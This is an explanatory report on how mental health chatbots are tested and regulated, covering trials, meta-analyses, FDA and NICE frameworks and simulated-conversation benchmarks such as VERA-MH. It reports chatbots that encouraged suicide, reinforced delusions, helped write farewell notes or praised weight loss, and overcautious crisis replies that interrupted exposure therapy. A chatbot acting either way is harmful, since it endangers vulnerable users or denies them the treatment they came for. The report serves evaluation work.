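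"Clinically validated" in the paper's title means that doctors checked the method's scoring, not that the method was shown to predict harm to patients. Twenty-seven doctors rated a sample of exchanges. Their ratings agreed only moderately with the automated scores, and slightly less with each other. None of the ten doctors who gave a specialty was a psychiatrist. A psychiatrist on the research team separately rated a third of the conversations and agreed with the automated scores more closely than the doctors did.

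The Common Sense Media assessment argues that a chatbot offering endless reassurance could make obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) worse, because people with OCD often seek reassurance and treatment teaches them to do without it. The assessment calls this the clearest example of harm built into the design. Yet in the 810 conversations, concern was lowest for users with OCD and for those who mainly wanted reassurance. For now, the argument is based more on knowledge of how OCD works than on test results. It could still be right, since the harm would build up over weeks of use and ten turns may be too few to show it.

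Weilnhammer and colleagues also tested replacing the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a safer one and letting the conversation continue. Scores over the next five turns fell by about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale. Correcting one early reply might therefore help a little, but a guardrail would have to keep monitoring the rest of the conversation.

### Scripts, free testing and long conversations

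| Test | What it covered | Who wrote the user's messages | Length | Who judged the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media | Five mental health apps | Researchers, freely | Single messages and longer conversations | Psychiatrists reading transcripts |
| Pichowicz and colleagues | 29 chatbots | Researchers, from a fixed script | A short series of messages | Researchers, using preset criteria |
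| Ramaswamy and colleagues | ChatGPT Health | Researchers, from fixed cases | One message | Researchers, noting whether the banner appeared |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | Nine general-purpose models | A language model playing a character | Up to ten turns | A language model, partly checked by doctors |

A fixed script is best for comparing products because every chatbot gets the same messages and another team can repeat the test. But a script would probably have missed the weakness in Wysa's crisis pathway, because a tester had to notice and press the "You misunderstood" button to find it. Unscripted testing finds such weaknesses, but the results depend on what the testers think to try and how long they persist.

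Tests that use single messages are good for finding causes. Ramaswamy and colleagues changed only the medical findings, so they could show that those findings switched off the banner. That would have been almost impossible to show in free conversation. Long conversations are better for finding warnings that the app fails to connect and replies that get gradually worse. A test of single messages covers very little of what an app advertised as a daily companion is meant to do.

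It also matters whether testers used the finished product. Weilnhammer and colleagues tested the models directly, without the filters and instructions that companies add to consumer apps. A consumer app could be safer than the model inside it, or have faults of its own, such as Wysa's lost safety plan.

### Which results are already out of date?

The developers of all nine models in the 810 conversations have released newer ones. The test itself included successors to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Grok 3, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have since replaced GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 and Grok 4 as their leading models. The ChatGPT Health results come from a small version of GPT-5 in the product's first week. The 29-chatbot test dates from 2025, and the chatbots' makers may have changed the underlying models without renaming the apps.

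Newer models have generally done better. In the 810 conversations, they scored as less concerning than older models from the same developer, except for xAI's Grok. Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026) reports on a larger test by the nonprofit Transluce, which simulated more than 50,000 conversations with dozens of models. Leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions. Most were still too willing to help with tasks such as writing a farewell note when the user's distress should have been apparent.

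In an earlier test, Common Sense Media (2025) similarly found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide but still often failed to recognise other mental health conditions in teenagers. Tests of scattered or disguised warning signs will therefore probably stay useful for longer than tests of explicit statements of danger. An app may gain some of these improvements just by switching to a newer model, but the switch won't fix a crisis pathway that closes when the user presses a button.

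## What clinical evidence would be enough?

A seller who claims that a chatbot relieves depression should have at least one randomised trial of that chatbot, in people similar to its intended users. A claim that the chatbot is safe needs different evidence, because serious harms are rare and most trials are too small to measure how often they occur. Dozens of mental health chatbots have been tested in randomised trials, and on average they help a little. But most of those trials tested scripted chatbots, and more than half reported no systematic monitoring for harm.

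### Why the comparison group matters

A randomised trial assigns the tool to participants by chance. With enough participants, the groups start out alike on average, even in ways that nobody measured. They are also equally likely to recover on their own, so a later difference between them is probably due to the tool.

A trial of Wysa in London shows why a control group is needed. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* describes 76 patients who were waiting for talking therapy from the National Health Service (NHS). Researchers randomly gave two-thirds of them the app. Over 12 weeks, depression scores improved by an average of 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 points without it. Without the control group, a seller could have credited the app with the whole improvement. However, 30 patients dropped out, and the remaining 46 were too few to rule out a real difference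 of a point or two.

A waiting list is the easiest comparison to beat. People on it know they are getting nothing, and some may put off looking for other help. People given the chatbot get attention, a routine and a reason to expect improvement, which might help even if the chatbot's techniques did nothing. Passive material, such as an e-book about depression, is a harder test because it gives the control group information and some hope of benefit. An active programme, such as group therapy or a chatbot that only makes friendly conversation, is harder still. Comparison with the friendly chatbot would show whether the therapeutic content adds anything. Comparison with group therapy would show how the chatbot performs against a service that people might otherwise use.

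The choice of comparison group can change the result a great deal. *Art therapy for depression*, a review of trials of a different treatment, found an effect size of 0.63 against no treatment but 0.30 against attention or other interventions. An effect size is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary from person to person. The uncertainty ranges of the two estimates overlap, but if attention itself helps, it would produce a gap like this.

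Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI may help reduce anxiety in young adults* describes a trial that randomly assigned 995 distressed university students to a chatbot called Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. After 12 weeks, anxiety had improved modestly more with Kai than with either alternative, and the difference was still present three months later. Including group therapy makes the trial much more useful to a university choosing between services than a comparison with a waiting list alone. However, the students reported their own symptoms and knew which service they had received.

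### What the Therabot trial established

The best-known test of a generative chatbot is the trial of Therabot, a research chatbot from Dartmouth. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 210 US adults recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms. They had significant symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave 106 of them Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

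| Symptoms | Average improvement after 4 weeks: Therabot | After 4 weeks: waiting list | After 8 weeks: Therabot | After 8 weeks: waiting list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 6.13 | 2.63 | 7.93 | 4.22 |
| Generalised anxiety | 2.32 | 0.13 | 3.18 | 1.11 |
| Eating-disorder concerns | 9.83 | 1.66 | 10.23 | 3.70 |

Each row uses a different scale, so the points aren't comparable between conditions. The published effect sizes range from 0.63 to 0.90, which is large for a chatbot. But by week eight, depression in the waiting-list group had improved more than half as much as in the Therabot group.

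The trial tested Therabot only with staff monitoring it, so its results don't show how the chatbot would perform if a company released it without that monitoring. Nicholas Jacobson, whose Dartmouth team built Therabot, told an advisory committee that staff monitored all messages in near real time, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). *Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots* (Sohn, Ha and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies such as medical advice. If a company released Therabot to 100,000 people and the same rate held, staff would have to correct about 12,000 replies.

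The trial also had no group treated by human therapists. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that participants could trust and communicate with Therabot to a degree comparable to working with a professional. This finding describes how they felt about the chatbot and doesn't show that they recovered as well as they would have in therapy.

Experts disagree about how much the trial proves. At the committee's meeting, Jacobson cited its strong results, while Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association said there was no high-quality evidence that generative AI can deliver mental health treatment. Trainum's standard seems too strict if it excludes a randomised trial with effects this large. But one trial, run by the chatbot's developers with a waiting list as the control, is weak support for letting the chatbot treat patients without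 supervision.

### Thirty-nine trials and a small average benefit

Sohn and colleagues combined the results of 39 randomised trials published up to October 2025. The average effect size was 0.31 for depression (95% interval 0.17 to 0.46) and 0.28 for anxiety (0.05 to 0.51). If depression scores have a standard deviation of 6 points on a common 27-point questionnaire, an effect of 0.31 is about 2 points. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen chatbot user would be doing better than a randomly chosen control participant about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

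The reviewers judged 35 of the 39 trials to be at high risk of bias, mainly because participants knew whether they had a chatbot and rated their own symptoms. Some of a 2-point benefit could therefore come from people giving the answers they thought researchers wanted. The results could still be right, and trials of human therapy have much the same problem. For depression, the reviewers also found signs that small trials with disappointing results had gone unpublished.

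The effect on depression depended heavily on who took part. It was 0.64 in people with a clinical condition, 0.34 in those with milder symptoms and 0.07 in people without notable symptoms. Sohn and colleagues suggest that regression to the mean may explain part of this pattern, since people who start with extreme scores tend to score closer to average later. That seems unlikely to explain much, because it should affect the chatbot and control groups equally. A simpler explanation is that people who aren't depressed have little room to improve. A trial in depressed patients therefore doesn't support a seller's claim that a chatbot keeps healthy students well.

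Only eight of the trials tested generative chatbots, and their combined effect was not statistically significant, perhaps only because there were so few trials. Even so, the maker of a new generative chatbot can't use the overall effect of 0.31 as evidence for their product, because that figure comes mostly from chatbots that choose among prepared replies. The reviewers also found no significant difference between types of control group, but the trials varied so much that they could easily have missed one.

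Other reviews report similar results. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* combined ten trials and found a small benefit for depression but no significant one for anxiety. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* combined 11 trials with 2,220 participants and estimated a larger average benefit for depression, 0.46, but its forecast for a new setting ranged from a very large benefit of 1.50 to a harmful effect of 0.58. A favourable average is a good reason to run a trial of a new chatbot, but results vary too much for the average to replace that trial.

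### Did the benefits of Alongside fade?

A published study of Alongside, the school chatbot that Common Sense Media rated a low risk, had no control group. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* (Cohen et al., 2025) used data from five schools in Texas and New Mexico. Students rated their distress on a 40-point scale when they signed up, and again after one and three months. The analysis included students who had completed at least one chat after the introductory session.

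| Follow-up | Students | Average distress before | Average distress after | Clearly improved | Clearly worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 43 | 14.33 | 12.42 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 months | 85 | 14.67 | 14.05 | 10 | 9 |

The drop after one month was statistically significant, but the drop after three months was not. The benefit may have faded, but only 26 students answered all three surveys, so the two rows mostly describe different people. The three-month survey also coincided with end-of-year exams.

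Students who started with high distress seemed to do better. In an unplanned analysis, the average score of 42 such students fell from 20.95 to 17.71 over three months. The published averages imply that the other 43 students' average rose from about 8.5 to 10.5. Regression to the mean is a likely explanation when high scores fall and low scores rise, and without a control group nobody can tell how much of the change came from the chatbot.

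The main result, a three-month comparison, includes only 85 of the 3,419 students who were eligible to use Alongside. Some of the reasons were practical, such as a survey that didn't work on phones. Another reason was that one school became reluctant to push for more surveys after over 36% of students there reported thoughts of self-harm and following up with them overwhelmed the counsellors. A study that asks teenagers about self-harm needs enough staff to respond to the answers.

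Alongside paid for the research and collected the data, and two of its employees helped write the paper, but Northwestern University researchers did the analysis. The paper reports its null results plainly and calls for a randomised study. The company's publicity was more confident. K-12 Dive's *New teen mental health report reveals top stressors* (2025) reports that 76% of high-risk students had no suicidal thoughts after three months, by their own account, and that 25% of students with clinically significant anxiety no longer met diagnostic criteria. Both figures could be true even if the app didn't help. The Cohen study measured anxiety with two questions, which can't establish whether a student meets diagnostic criteria. The evidence supports a claim more like "students who used Alongside reported slightly less distress after a month, and we don't yet know whether the app was the cause."

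### Why proof of safety takes more people

A trial the size of Therabot's has about an 80% chance of detecting an average benefit of 0.4 standard deviations, because every participant's score contributes to the estimate. Rare harms are harder to detect because most participants won't experience them. If none of the 106 Therabot users had suffered a particular serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 2.8%, or about one person in 35. To rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 users with no cases.

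Even if a team observed harm among a chatbot's users, it would not know whether the chatbot had caused it. If 1 in 1,000 depressed people attempted suicide during a study period, and a chatbot doubled that rate, a randomised trial would need about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No prototype team could run a trial that large, and few companies would be willing to.

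Small trials can still collect useful safety evidence if researchers decide beforehand what counts as harm, ask both groups about it and report how many people got worse. Of the 39 trials that Sohn and colleagues reviewed, 23 reported no systematic safety monitoring or data on harms. Medical Dialogues' *Conversational AI platform provides Modest Mental Health Benefits in Students* reports no serious adverse effects for Kai. If about a third of the 995 students used the chatbot, that result rules out a rate above roughly 1 in 110.

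For rarer harms, developers have to combine several weaker kinds of evidence. They can test how a chatbot responds to dangerous situations, using benchmarks or people who play users in crisis, and then monitor real users after release. Neither method gives a reliable estimate of how much harm the chatbot causes, but both can reveal specific faults that a company can fix, such as congratulating someone with an eating disorder on losing weight. A fault like this needs correcting whatever the chatbot's average effect on depression.

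### What a crisis detector needs instead

A crisis detector needs testing on live conversations in the service where it will run. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* (Johnson, 2026) reviewed 66 studies of general-purpose models and classed only seven as prospective, meaning the data were collected live. Another 37 used written scenarios or simulations. In the studies that could be pooled for screening and diagnosis, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a recall of 0.83, with an interval from 0.38 to 0.97. That interval is too wide for a helpline to plan around, and GPT-4 is no longer a current model.

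A better study would run the detector on real conversations without showing staff its alarms. Clinicians who didn't know which conversations it had flagged would label all the flagged ones and a random sample of the rest. If the detector caught 90 of 100 crises, the 95% confidence interval for its recall would run from about 0.83 to 0.94. At a crisis rate of 0.5%, a service would need around 20,000 conversations to find 100 crises. Another study would have to test whether the alarms help anyone, perhaps by turning them on for staff at randomly chosen times and comparing how quickly people in danger reached a counsellor.

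### How official frameworks match evidence to risk

In the UK, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) publishes evidence standards for digital tools that the NHS might buy. NICE sorts the tools by what they do. Tier A covers software that saves staff time without directly affecting patients' health, and tier B covers tools such as health diaries and apps that promote healthy habits. Tools that diagnose, treat or guide care fall into tier C, where NICE expects the strongest evidence, including a good study of whether the tool improves outcomes. A mood diary would normally belong in tier B, but claiming that it treats depression would move it to tier C. NICE also sets fewer standards for promising tools that enter early use while their makers collect more evidence.

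In Germany, doctors can prescribe listed health apps, known as DiGA, and public insurers pay for them, in some cases before their benefit is proven. To get a permanent listing, a maker must show in a comparative study that its app improves patients' health or how they manage their care. A maker with promising early data can get a provisional listing for a year, which the regulator may extend, while it completes the study. Apps in the highest risk class that the scheme accepts can't be listed provisionally. Provisional listing gives a young company income and a deadline, but patients use the app before anyone knows whether it works.

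The FDA has no equivalent list for chatbots, but in November 2025 it asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee what evidence should support generative AI devices for mental health. The committee considered several versions of a hypothetical chatbot for depression.

| Hypothetical product | Evidence and safeguards the committee wanted |
|---|---|
| Prescription chatbot for adults with major depression | A stronger comparison than a waiting list; measures of daily functioning as well as symptoms; the rate of missed safety events; testing that starts under clinicians' oversight |
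| The same chatbot sold without a prescription to people already diagnosed | Use in mild cases only; evidence as strong as for supervised use; long-term safety data |
| A chatbot that diagnoses and treats depression by itself | Close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses; extensive randomised trials; a way to stop or call for help when unsure |
| A chatbot that does this for several conditions | A very high bar, including long-term research and close monitoring in real use |
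| Prescription chatbot for people aged 21 or under | Large controlled trials in young people; continuous oversight by clinicians |

The committee's requirements become stricter as a person becomes less likely to notice a mistake. By this standard, the Therabot trial is a good start for the least risky product, but its waiting-list comparison would not be enough. The committee only advises the FDA, so its requirements are not binding.

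In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI medical devices in general and asked for comments on assessing risk, testing before sale and monitoring afterwards (FDA, 2026). According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper proposes judging a device by how independently it acts and how serious a wrong output would be. The Chamber supports the idea but warns that a badly calibrated version could delay useful products. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reports that the agency received hundreds of comments.

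The FDA has not yet authorised a generative AI product for a mental health condition. Moen's *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (2026) found none among the 1,614 devices on the agency's AI list in late September. However, the FDA has begun letting some companies provide devices before full authorisation, through a pilot called TEMPO. Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* lists a behavioural health app from SonderMind among the participants. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) objects that AI is reaching patients before it has been shown to be safe. The same objection applies to Germany's provisional listings, and in both cases the answer depends on how closely patients are monitored in the meantime.

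### How much to ask of an early prototype

There are good reasons to require less evidence for a new tool. A developer may replace the underlying model before a trial of the old one is published. Small companies told the FDA committee that slow and unpredictable reviews keep useful products from patients. Many people who can't find a therapist already use general-purpose chatbots, so blocking a purpose-built tool may push some of them towards something worse. Nobody can justify a large trial before a small pilot has shown that people will use the tool.

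Patricia Areán, a clinical researcher who spoke to the committee, described a sensible order for testing a chatbot. Developers would first show that it can safely affect the problem it targets, then test whether it works under good conditions, and then test it in ordinary care. New therapeutic strategies that emerged along the way would need their own trials, but a team could fix bugs and improve wording without starting again.

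None of these arguments requires a builder to claim a benefit before testing it. A student team that calls its chatbot experimental doesn't need a trial, and it can meet this standard with almost no effort because it chooses its own wording.

A product that makes modest claims still needs safety testing. Derrick Hull of Slingshot AI asked the committee to confirm that wellness products such as Ash can remain low-risk under existing rules, and said the app repeatedly tells users that it can't diagnose them. Diana Zuckerman, president of the health research nonprofit NCHR, replied in effect that the line between wellness and treatment is unreliable, because vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. Her point is persuasive for any chatbot that invites people to talk about their feelings. Builders should have evidence for the benefits they claim and should test whether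 the product is safe in the ways people are likely to use it.

### The least evidence for each type of claim

These are minimum standards for honest wording, and a regulator or hospital may reasonably ask for more.

| Claim | Least evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| "Uses exercises drawn from CBT" | A qualified person has compared the exercises, and a sample of conversations, with an established CBT manual |
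| "Clinically designed" | A public account of which clinicians took part and which decisions they made |
| "Users find it helpful" | A survey that reports how many people answered and how many stopped using the tool |
| "Catches 90% of crisis messages" | Counts from independently labelled messages that played no part in building the tool, with the source of the messages stated; for a claim about a live service, real conversations from that service, including a random sample of those without an alarm |
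| "Reduces symptoms of depression" | A randomised trial of essentially the same version, in the people named, with the main outcome chosen in advance; a waiting-list trial supports only "better than waiting" |
| "As effective as a therapist" | A randomised comparison with therapists, large enough to rule out a meaningfully worse result |
| "Lasting improvement" | The same trial evidence, with a follow-up as long as the period claimed and an account of who dropped out |
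| "Safe for people in crisis" | Deliberate tests of crisis situations, recorded harms and missed crises among real users, and continued monitoring, with a statement of how rare a harm the data could have detected |
| "Ready to deploy" | A pilot in a similar service that reports the number of alarms, the staff time they took and what happened after failures |
| "HIPAA compliant" | A review of how the seller handles health data under that law; no clinical study is needed |
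| "FDA authorised" | An FDA record that names this product and the use being advertised |

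## Can expert ratings and automated benchmarks show that a chatbot is safe?

Expert ratings and automated benchmarks can show whether a chatbot follows particular safety rules in simulated conversations, but not whether it is safe for its real users or gives them good care. They are still worth having, because most prototype teams will never run a trial, and an automated test of how a chatbot responds to suicidal users costs a few hundred dollars.

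### How VERA-MH works

VERA-MH is an open-source test from the mental health company Spring Health. The current version covers only suicide risk and has three steps (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026, *VERA-MH*).

1. A language model plays the users. It works from 100 personas, each with an age, a history and a level of suicide risk. Thirty are at high risk, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at none. The team recommends two conversations per persona, each with up to 30 turns. The model writes new messages every time, so a chatbot can't pass by memorising a script.
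2. A second model judges each conversation by answering up to 35 questions, mostly yes or no, about specific faults. The questions fall under five headings: whether the chatbot notices possible risk, asks about it directly, guides the user to human help, talks supportively, and respects the limits of AI. Under each heading the judge starts with the most serious faults and stops at the first one it finds. That fault sets the rating, either "High Potential for Harm" or "Suboptimal but Low Potential for Harm". A chatbot without a fault gets "Best Practice", and "Not Relevant" covers cases such as a user who shows no risk.
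3. The software turns the ratings into a table of 20 numbers, which shows how often the chatbot got each of the four ratings under each of the five headings.

Testing one chatbot this way cost about $220 in May 2026. Because the judge answers specific questions, a developer can also see which fault lowered a rating, such as not referring the user to a crisis line.

VERA-MH covers only the text of the chatbot's replies, not pop-ups or any staff who step in, so a chatbot with a good crisis team may be safer than its results suggest. But a fault like the one in Wysa's crisis pathway, which closed when the user pressed a button, might not affect the results. The test is in English, and its personas mostly reflect people in the US. Each conversation starts afresh, so the test can't detect harm that builds up over weeks.

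### What an agreement score means

An automated judge is only useful if clinicians would give similar ratings, and researchers need a fair way to measure that. Raw agreement can mislead, because two clinicians who call nearly everything safe will usually agree even if they are guessing. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

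Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0. In an invented example, two clinicians each rate 100 replies as harmful or safe and disagree on 10 of them.

| | Harmful replies are common | Harmful replies are rare |
|---|---|---|
| Both say harmful | 45 | 5 |
| Both say safe | 45 | 85 |
| They disagree | 10 | 10 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
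| Alpha | 0.80 | 0.45 |

The clinicians disagree equally often in both columns, but alpha is much lower when harmful replies are rare. The lower alpha is informative, since in that column they agree on only five of the 15 replies that either of them called harmful. Because alpha depends on how common harmful replies are, alphas from two studies aren't directly comparable if one study included far more of them than the other.

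### Does the automated judge agree with clinicians?

In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier version of VERA-MH using 90 conversations between ten personas and three general-purpose chatbots. Three of six clinicians rated each conversation under all five headings, without knowing which chatbot it came from.

Alpha among the clinicians was 0.77, above the team's threshold of 0.70 for reliable agreement. Any two clinicians rated the same conversation differently about 17% of the time, compared with roughly 72% expected by chance. In 27.5% of these disagreements, one clinician chose "Best Practice" and another chose "High Potential for Harm".

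The judge did about as well. Its alpha with the clinicians' majority view was 0.81 when the judge was OpenAI's GPT-4o, and ranged from 0.77 to 0.82 across the four judge models tested. These results were a big improvement on the pilot in Belli and colleagues' 2025 concept paper, where the judge matched individual clinicians' ratings only 41% to 60% of the time, depending on the heading, and tended to be too lenient.

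The judge is less dependable on the most serious ratings. When a majority of clinicians chose "High Potential for Harm", the four judge models agreed in only 77% to 85% of cases. If a judge that catches 80% of harmful conversations finds none in the recommended 200, 180 of them with at-risk personas, the chatbot's true rate of harmful conversations could still be as high as about 2%. OpenAI's estimate of suicidal planning among ChatGPT users amounts to roughly 1.2 million people a week. If each had one conversation, a 2% rate would mean about 24,000 harmful conversations a week.

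That calculation also depends on the simulated users behaving like real ones. Clinicians rated the realism of the simulated users' communication 2.9 out of 5 on average, and often found them repetitive. The team had told the model to give each user one of three levels of openness about their suicidal thoughts, from guarded to open. Clinicians' ratings matched the assigned level only 36.5% of the time, little better than chance.

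This is a serious weakness, because guarded users are probably the harder test. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports on another benchmark, made by the company Mpathic, for which 50 clinicians designed 300 role plays. The six models tested generally handled explicit suicide risk better than less obvious cases. A large simulation study by Transluce found a similar pattern. It used anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about real conversations to make its simulated users more realistic. That is probably better than asking clinicians whether a conversation feels real, since they are used to how people talk to therapists.

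Agreement between the judge and the clinicians also depended on the chatbot. With GPT-4o as the judge, alpha was 0.92 for conversations with GPT-4o and 0.71 for conversations with Google's newer Gemini 3. GPT-4o may have been better at judging its own replies, but those replies may also have been easier to rate, since the clinicians agreed with each other most about them. In practice sessions, the clinicians had found long, many-sided replies harder to rate consistently. A judge that works well on one generation of chatbots may therefore need rechecking on the next.

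All the authors hold equity in Spring Health, and all six clinicians worked there. The team has published the conversations, ratings and code, so outsiders can repeat the analysis. However, the current version has 100 personas and revised questions, and Bentley and colleagues say that updated versions need their own validation.

### Why three psychiatrists disagreed

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) got a much less encouraging result in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. Three psychiatrists rated 360 single replies that four language models gave to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and eating disorders. They used eight five-point scales, including empathy, correctness and severity of potential harm.

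The main measure was the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from differences between the replies rather than from the raters. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight scales, and values below 0.40 count as poor. Alpha ranged from −0.20 to 0.21.

The lowest value was for "boundaries", meaning how clearly the chatbot explained its limits. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 on this scale, and said in an interview that a high score required the chatbot to remind the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Another psychiatrist was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. The second psychiatrist gave 170 replies a 4, and the first gave 163 of those a 2.

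Each psychiatrist consistently applied a clear standard, but their standards differed, and this can push alpha below zero. If one rater gave every reply a 4 and another gave every reply a 2, they would never agree, while random pairs drawn from all their ratings would match about half the time.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists had different clinical philosophies. One looked first for anything that could hurt the user. Another asked whether the reply would keep a person engaged and lead them to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold answer would make someone close the chat. The third gave the most weight to culture and circumstances, which a chatbot often can't know. On this view, averaging their scores produces a standard that none of them holds.

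The interviews explain the boundaries scores well, but the evidence for three complete philosophies is weaker because only one psychiatrist represents each. The paper also describes the harm scales inconsistently. In the methods, 5 is the best score on every scale, but in the results, a high score means more harm. The strictest psychiatrist averaged above 4.7 on both harm scales, and so judged nearly every reply dangerous if 5 means most harmful, or harmless if 5 means best. If 5 means best, some of the poor agreement may come from a shortage of harmful replies, as in the right-hand column of the invented example.

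The psychiatrists also disagreed more about replies that might support suicidal thoughts than about replies concerning attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The average deviation on a five-point scale was 0.60 points for the first and 0.46 for the second, a statistically significant but small difference.

### Why one group agreed and the other didn't

| | Bentley and colleagues | Jafari and colleagues |
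|---|---|---|
| Raters | Six psychologists, counsellors and therapists from one company | Three psychiatrists chosen for their different backgrounds |
| Material | 90 whole conversations, all about suicide risk | 360 single replies, covering ten kinds of risk |
| Rating form | 30 specific items | Eight five-point scales |
| Preparation | Training, then feedback after each set of 30 conversations | One 90-minute session |
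| Alpha | 0.77 overall | −0.20 to 0.21, depending on the scale |

The rating form probably explains much of the difference. Two clinicians can easily agree on whether a chatbot gave a working crisis line, even if they would score its warmth differently. The VERA-MH rubric also rates a chatbot "Suboptimal" if it never reminds users it is an AI, so raters don't have to settle the dispute about boundaries themselves. Jafari's psychiatrists might well have filled in that item identically and still disagreed about whether the reminder matters.

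Training and a shared employer may have helped too. In the 2025 pilot, 15 clinicians using an earlier rubric rated conversations inconsistently, and the VERA-MH team responded by revising the rubric and planning more training. This doesn't show which change had more effect. Giving Jafari's three psychiatrists the VERA-MH form would be an easy way to find out.

Jafari and colleagues warn that long training may teach experts to conform rather than use their own judgment. Some conformity is desirable when clinicians rate responses against a crisis rule, such as a service's requirement that its chatbot always ask about suicidal thoughts. But high agreement shows only that they can apply the rule consistently. Researchers would need evidence about what happens to users to find out whether following the rule protects anyone.

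### When a safety response interrupts treatment

Replies that look safe can be bad therapy. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* examines this problem in prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder. The patient describes a traumatic memory in detail and stays with the distress to learn that it is bearable. A therapist who keeps offering comfort may teach the patient to avoid the memory instead.

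The researchers gave four language models 250 moments from simulated exposure therapy sessions. In one, a patient recalled sitting in a crashed car, facing oncoming traffic. The reference answer was just a request for the patient's distress level, which keeps the exercise going. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite told the patient to notice their feet on the floor, said they were safe, and mentioned emergency services. When a patient in another session recalled a hostage situation, the same model told them to follow the instructions of the authorities at the scene.

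Three other language models scored the replies. The researchers also tested the four models on 146 exercises in cognitive restructuring, the part of CBT that deals with unhelpful thoughts. They then added a statement of distress, such as "I've been having thoughts of hurting myself", to 29 ordinary exercises.

| Model | Exposure: acknowledged distress | Exposure: suited the therapy | CBT: ordinary exercises | CBT: distress added |
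|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.74 |

All scores run from 0 to 1, and the exposure columns cover the 175 "crisis-adjacent" moments, by far the largest group. Three models acknowledged the patient's distress every time, but two of them often gave replies that didn't suit the treatment, which a test of empathy alone would have missed. The judges flagged 274 cases in which a model mentioned crisis services during an exercise where they didn't belong. Every model except GPT-OSS-20B used the phrase "you are safe" in 34% to 42% of its replies.

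The evidence for the paper's most dramatic result is weaker, because only six of the 250 moments involved patients at imminent risk. In those moments, the reported scores for how well replies suited the therapy fell to between 0.22 and 0.33 for three of the four models. The paper also gives two different scores for Claude Sonnet there, 0.72 in one table and 0.33 in another. The judges disagreed about what suited the therapy, with one giving an average of 0.52 and another 0.90, and no clinician checked their scores. The transcripts are more convincing than the averages, because a reader can see that a patient remembering a hostage situation doesn't need instructions for escaping from one.

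The CBT results are less convincing as evidence of harm. When a client mentioned thoughts of self-harm, Claude Sonnet often acknowledged them, completed the exercise and then checked on the client's safety. The judges marked this down as interference and praised Qwen and Gemini for continuing without any such response. Under the VERA-MH rubric, however, failing to ask about possible suicidal thoughts counts as "High Potential for Harm". VERA-MH seems closer to good practice, since a therapist would normally want to ask a client about thoughts of self-harm.

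The paper attributes the problem to safety training, in which developers reward a model for cautious and comforting replies. This is plausible, but the study didn't compare the same models with and without that training. The models may instead have learned too little about exposure therapy. The paper also states that the models ranked in the same order in both treatments, but in its table Claude Sonnet did best in exposure therapy, and Qwen and Gemini did best in the CBT exercises with added distress.

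Still, the exposure examples show that a chatbot can be good at offering crisis help but bad at delivering treatment. VERA-MH rates an unnecessary safety response as "Suboptimal but Low Potential for Harm" at worst. That is reasonable for a general-purpose chatbot, which can't determine whether the user is in a therapy session or in danger. But in a product sold as exposure therapy, the same response could repeatedly interrupt treatment.

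Benchmarks are beginning to cover more than emergencies. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a test, developed with more than 80 licensed experts, that includes a wider range of conversations, such as those about relationships and everyday stress. This breadth is needed, but experts may find it harder to agree on a good answer to someone unhappy in a marriage than on whether a chatbot referred a suicidal user to a crisis line.

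### What a score of 82 lets a company say

Spring Health has also tested its own product, an assistant that helps members prepare for a first therapy session. Mathew reports in *How We Measured the Safety of our Mental Health AI* that the assistant first scored 76 out of 100 on VERA-MH. The company then improved what the assistant says between detecting a risk and handing the user to a clinician, and the score rose to 82.

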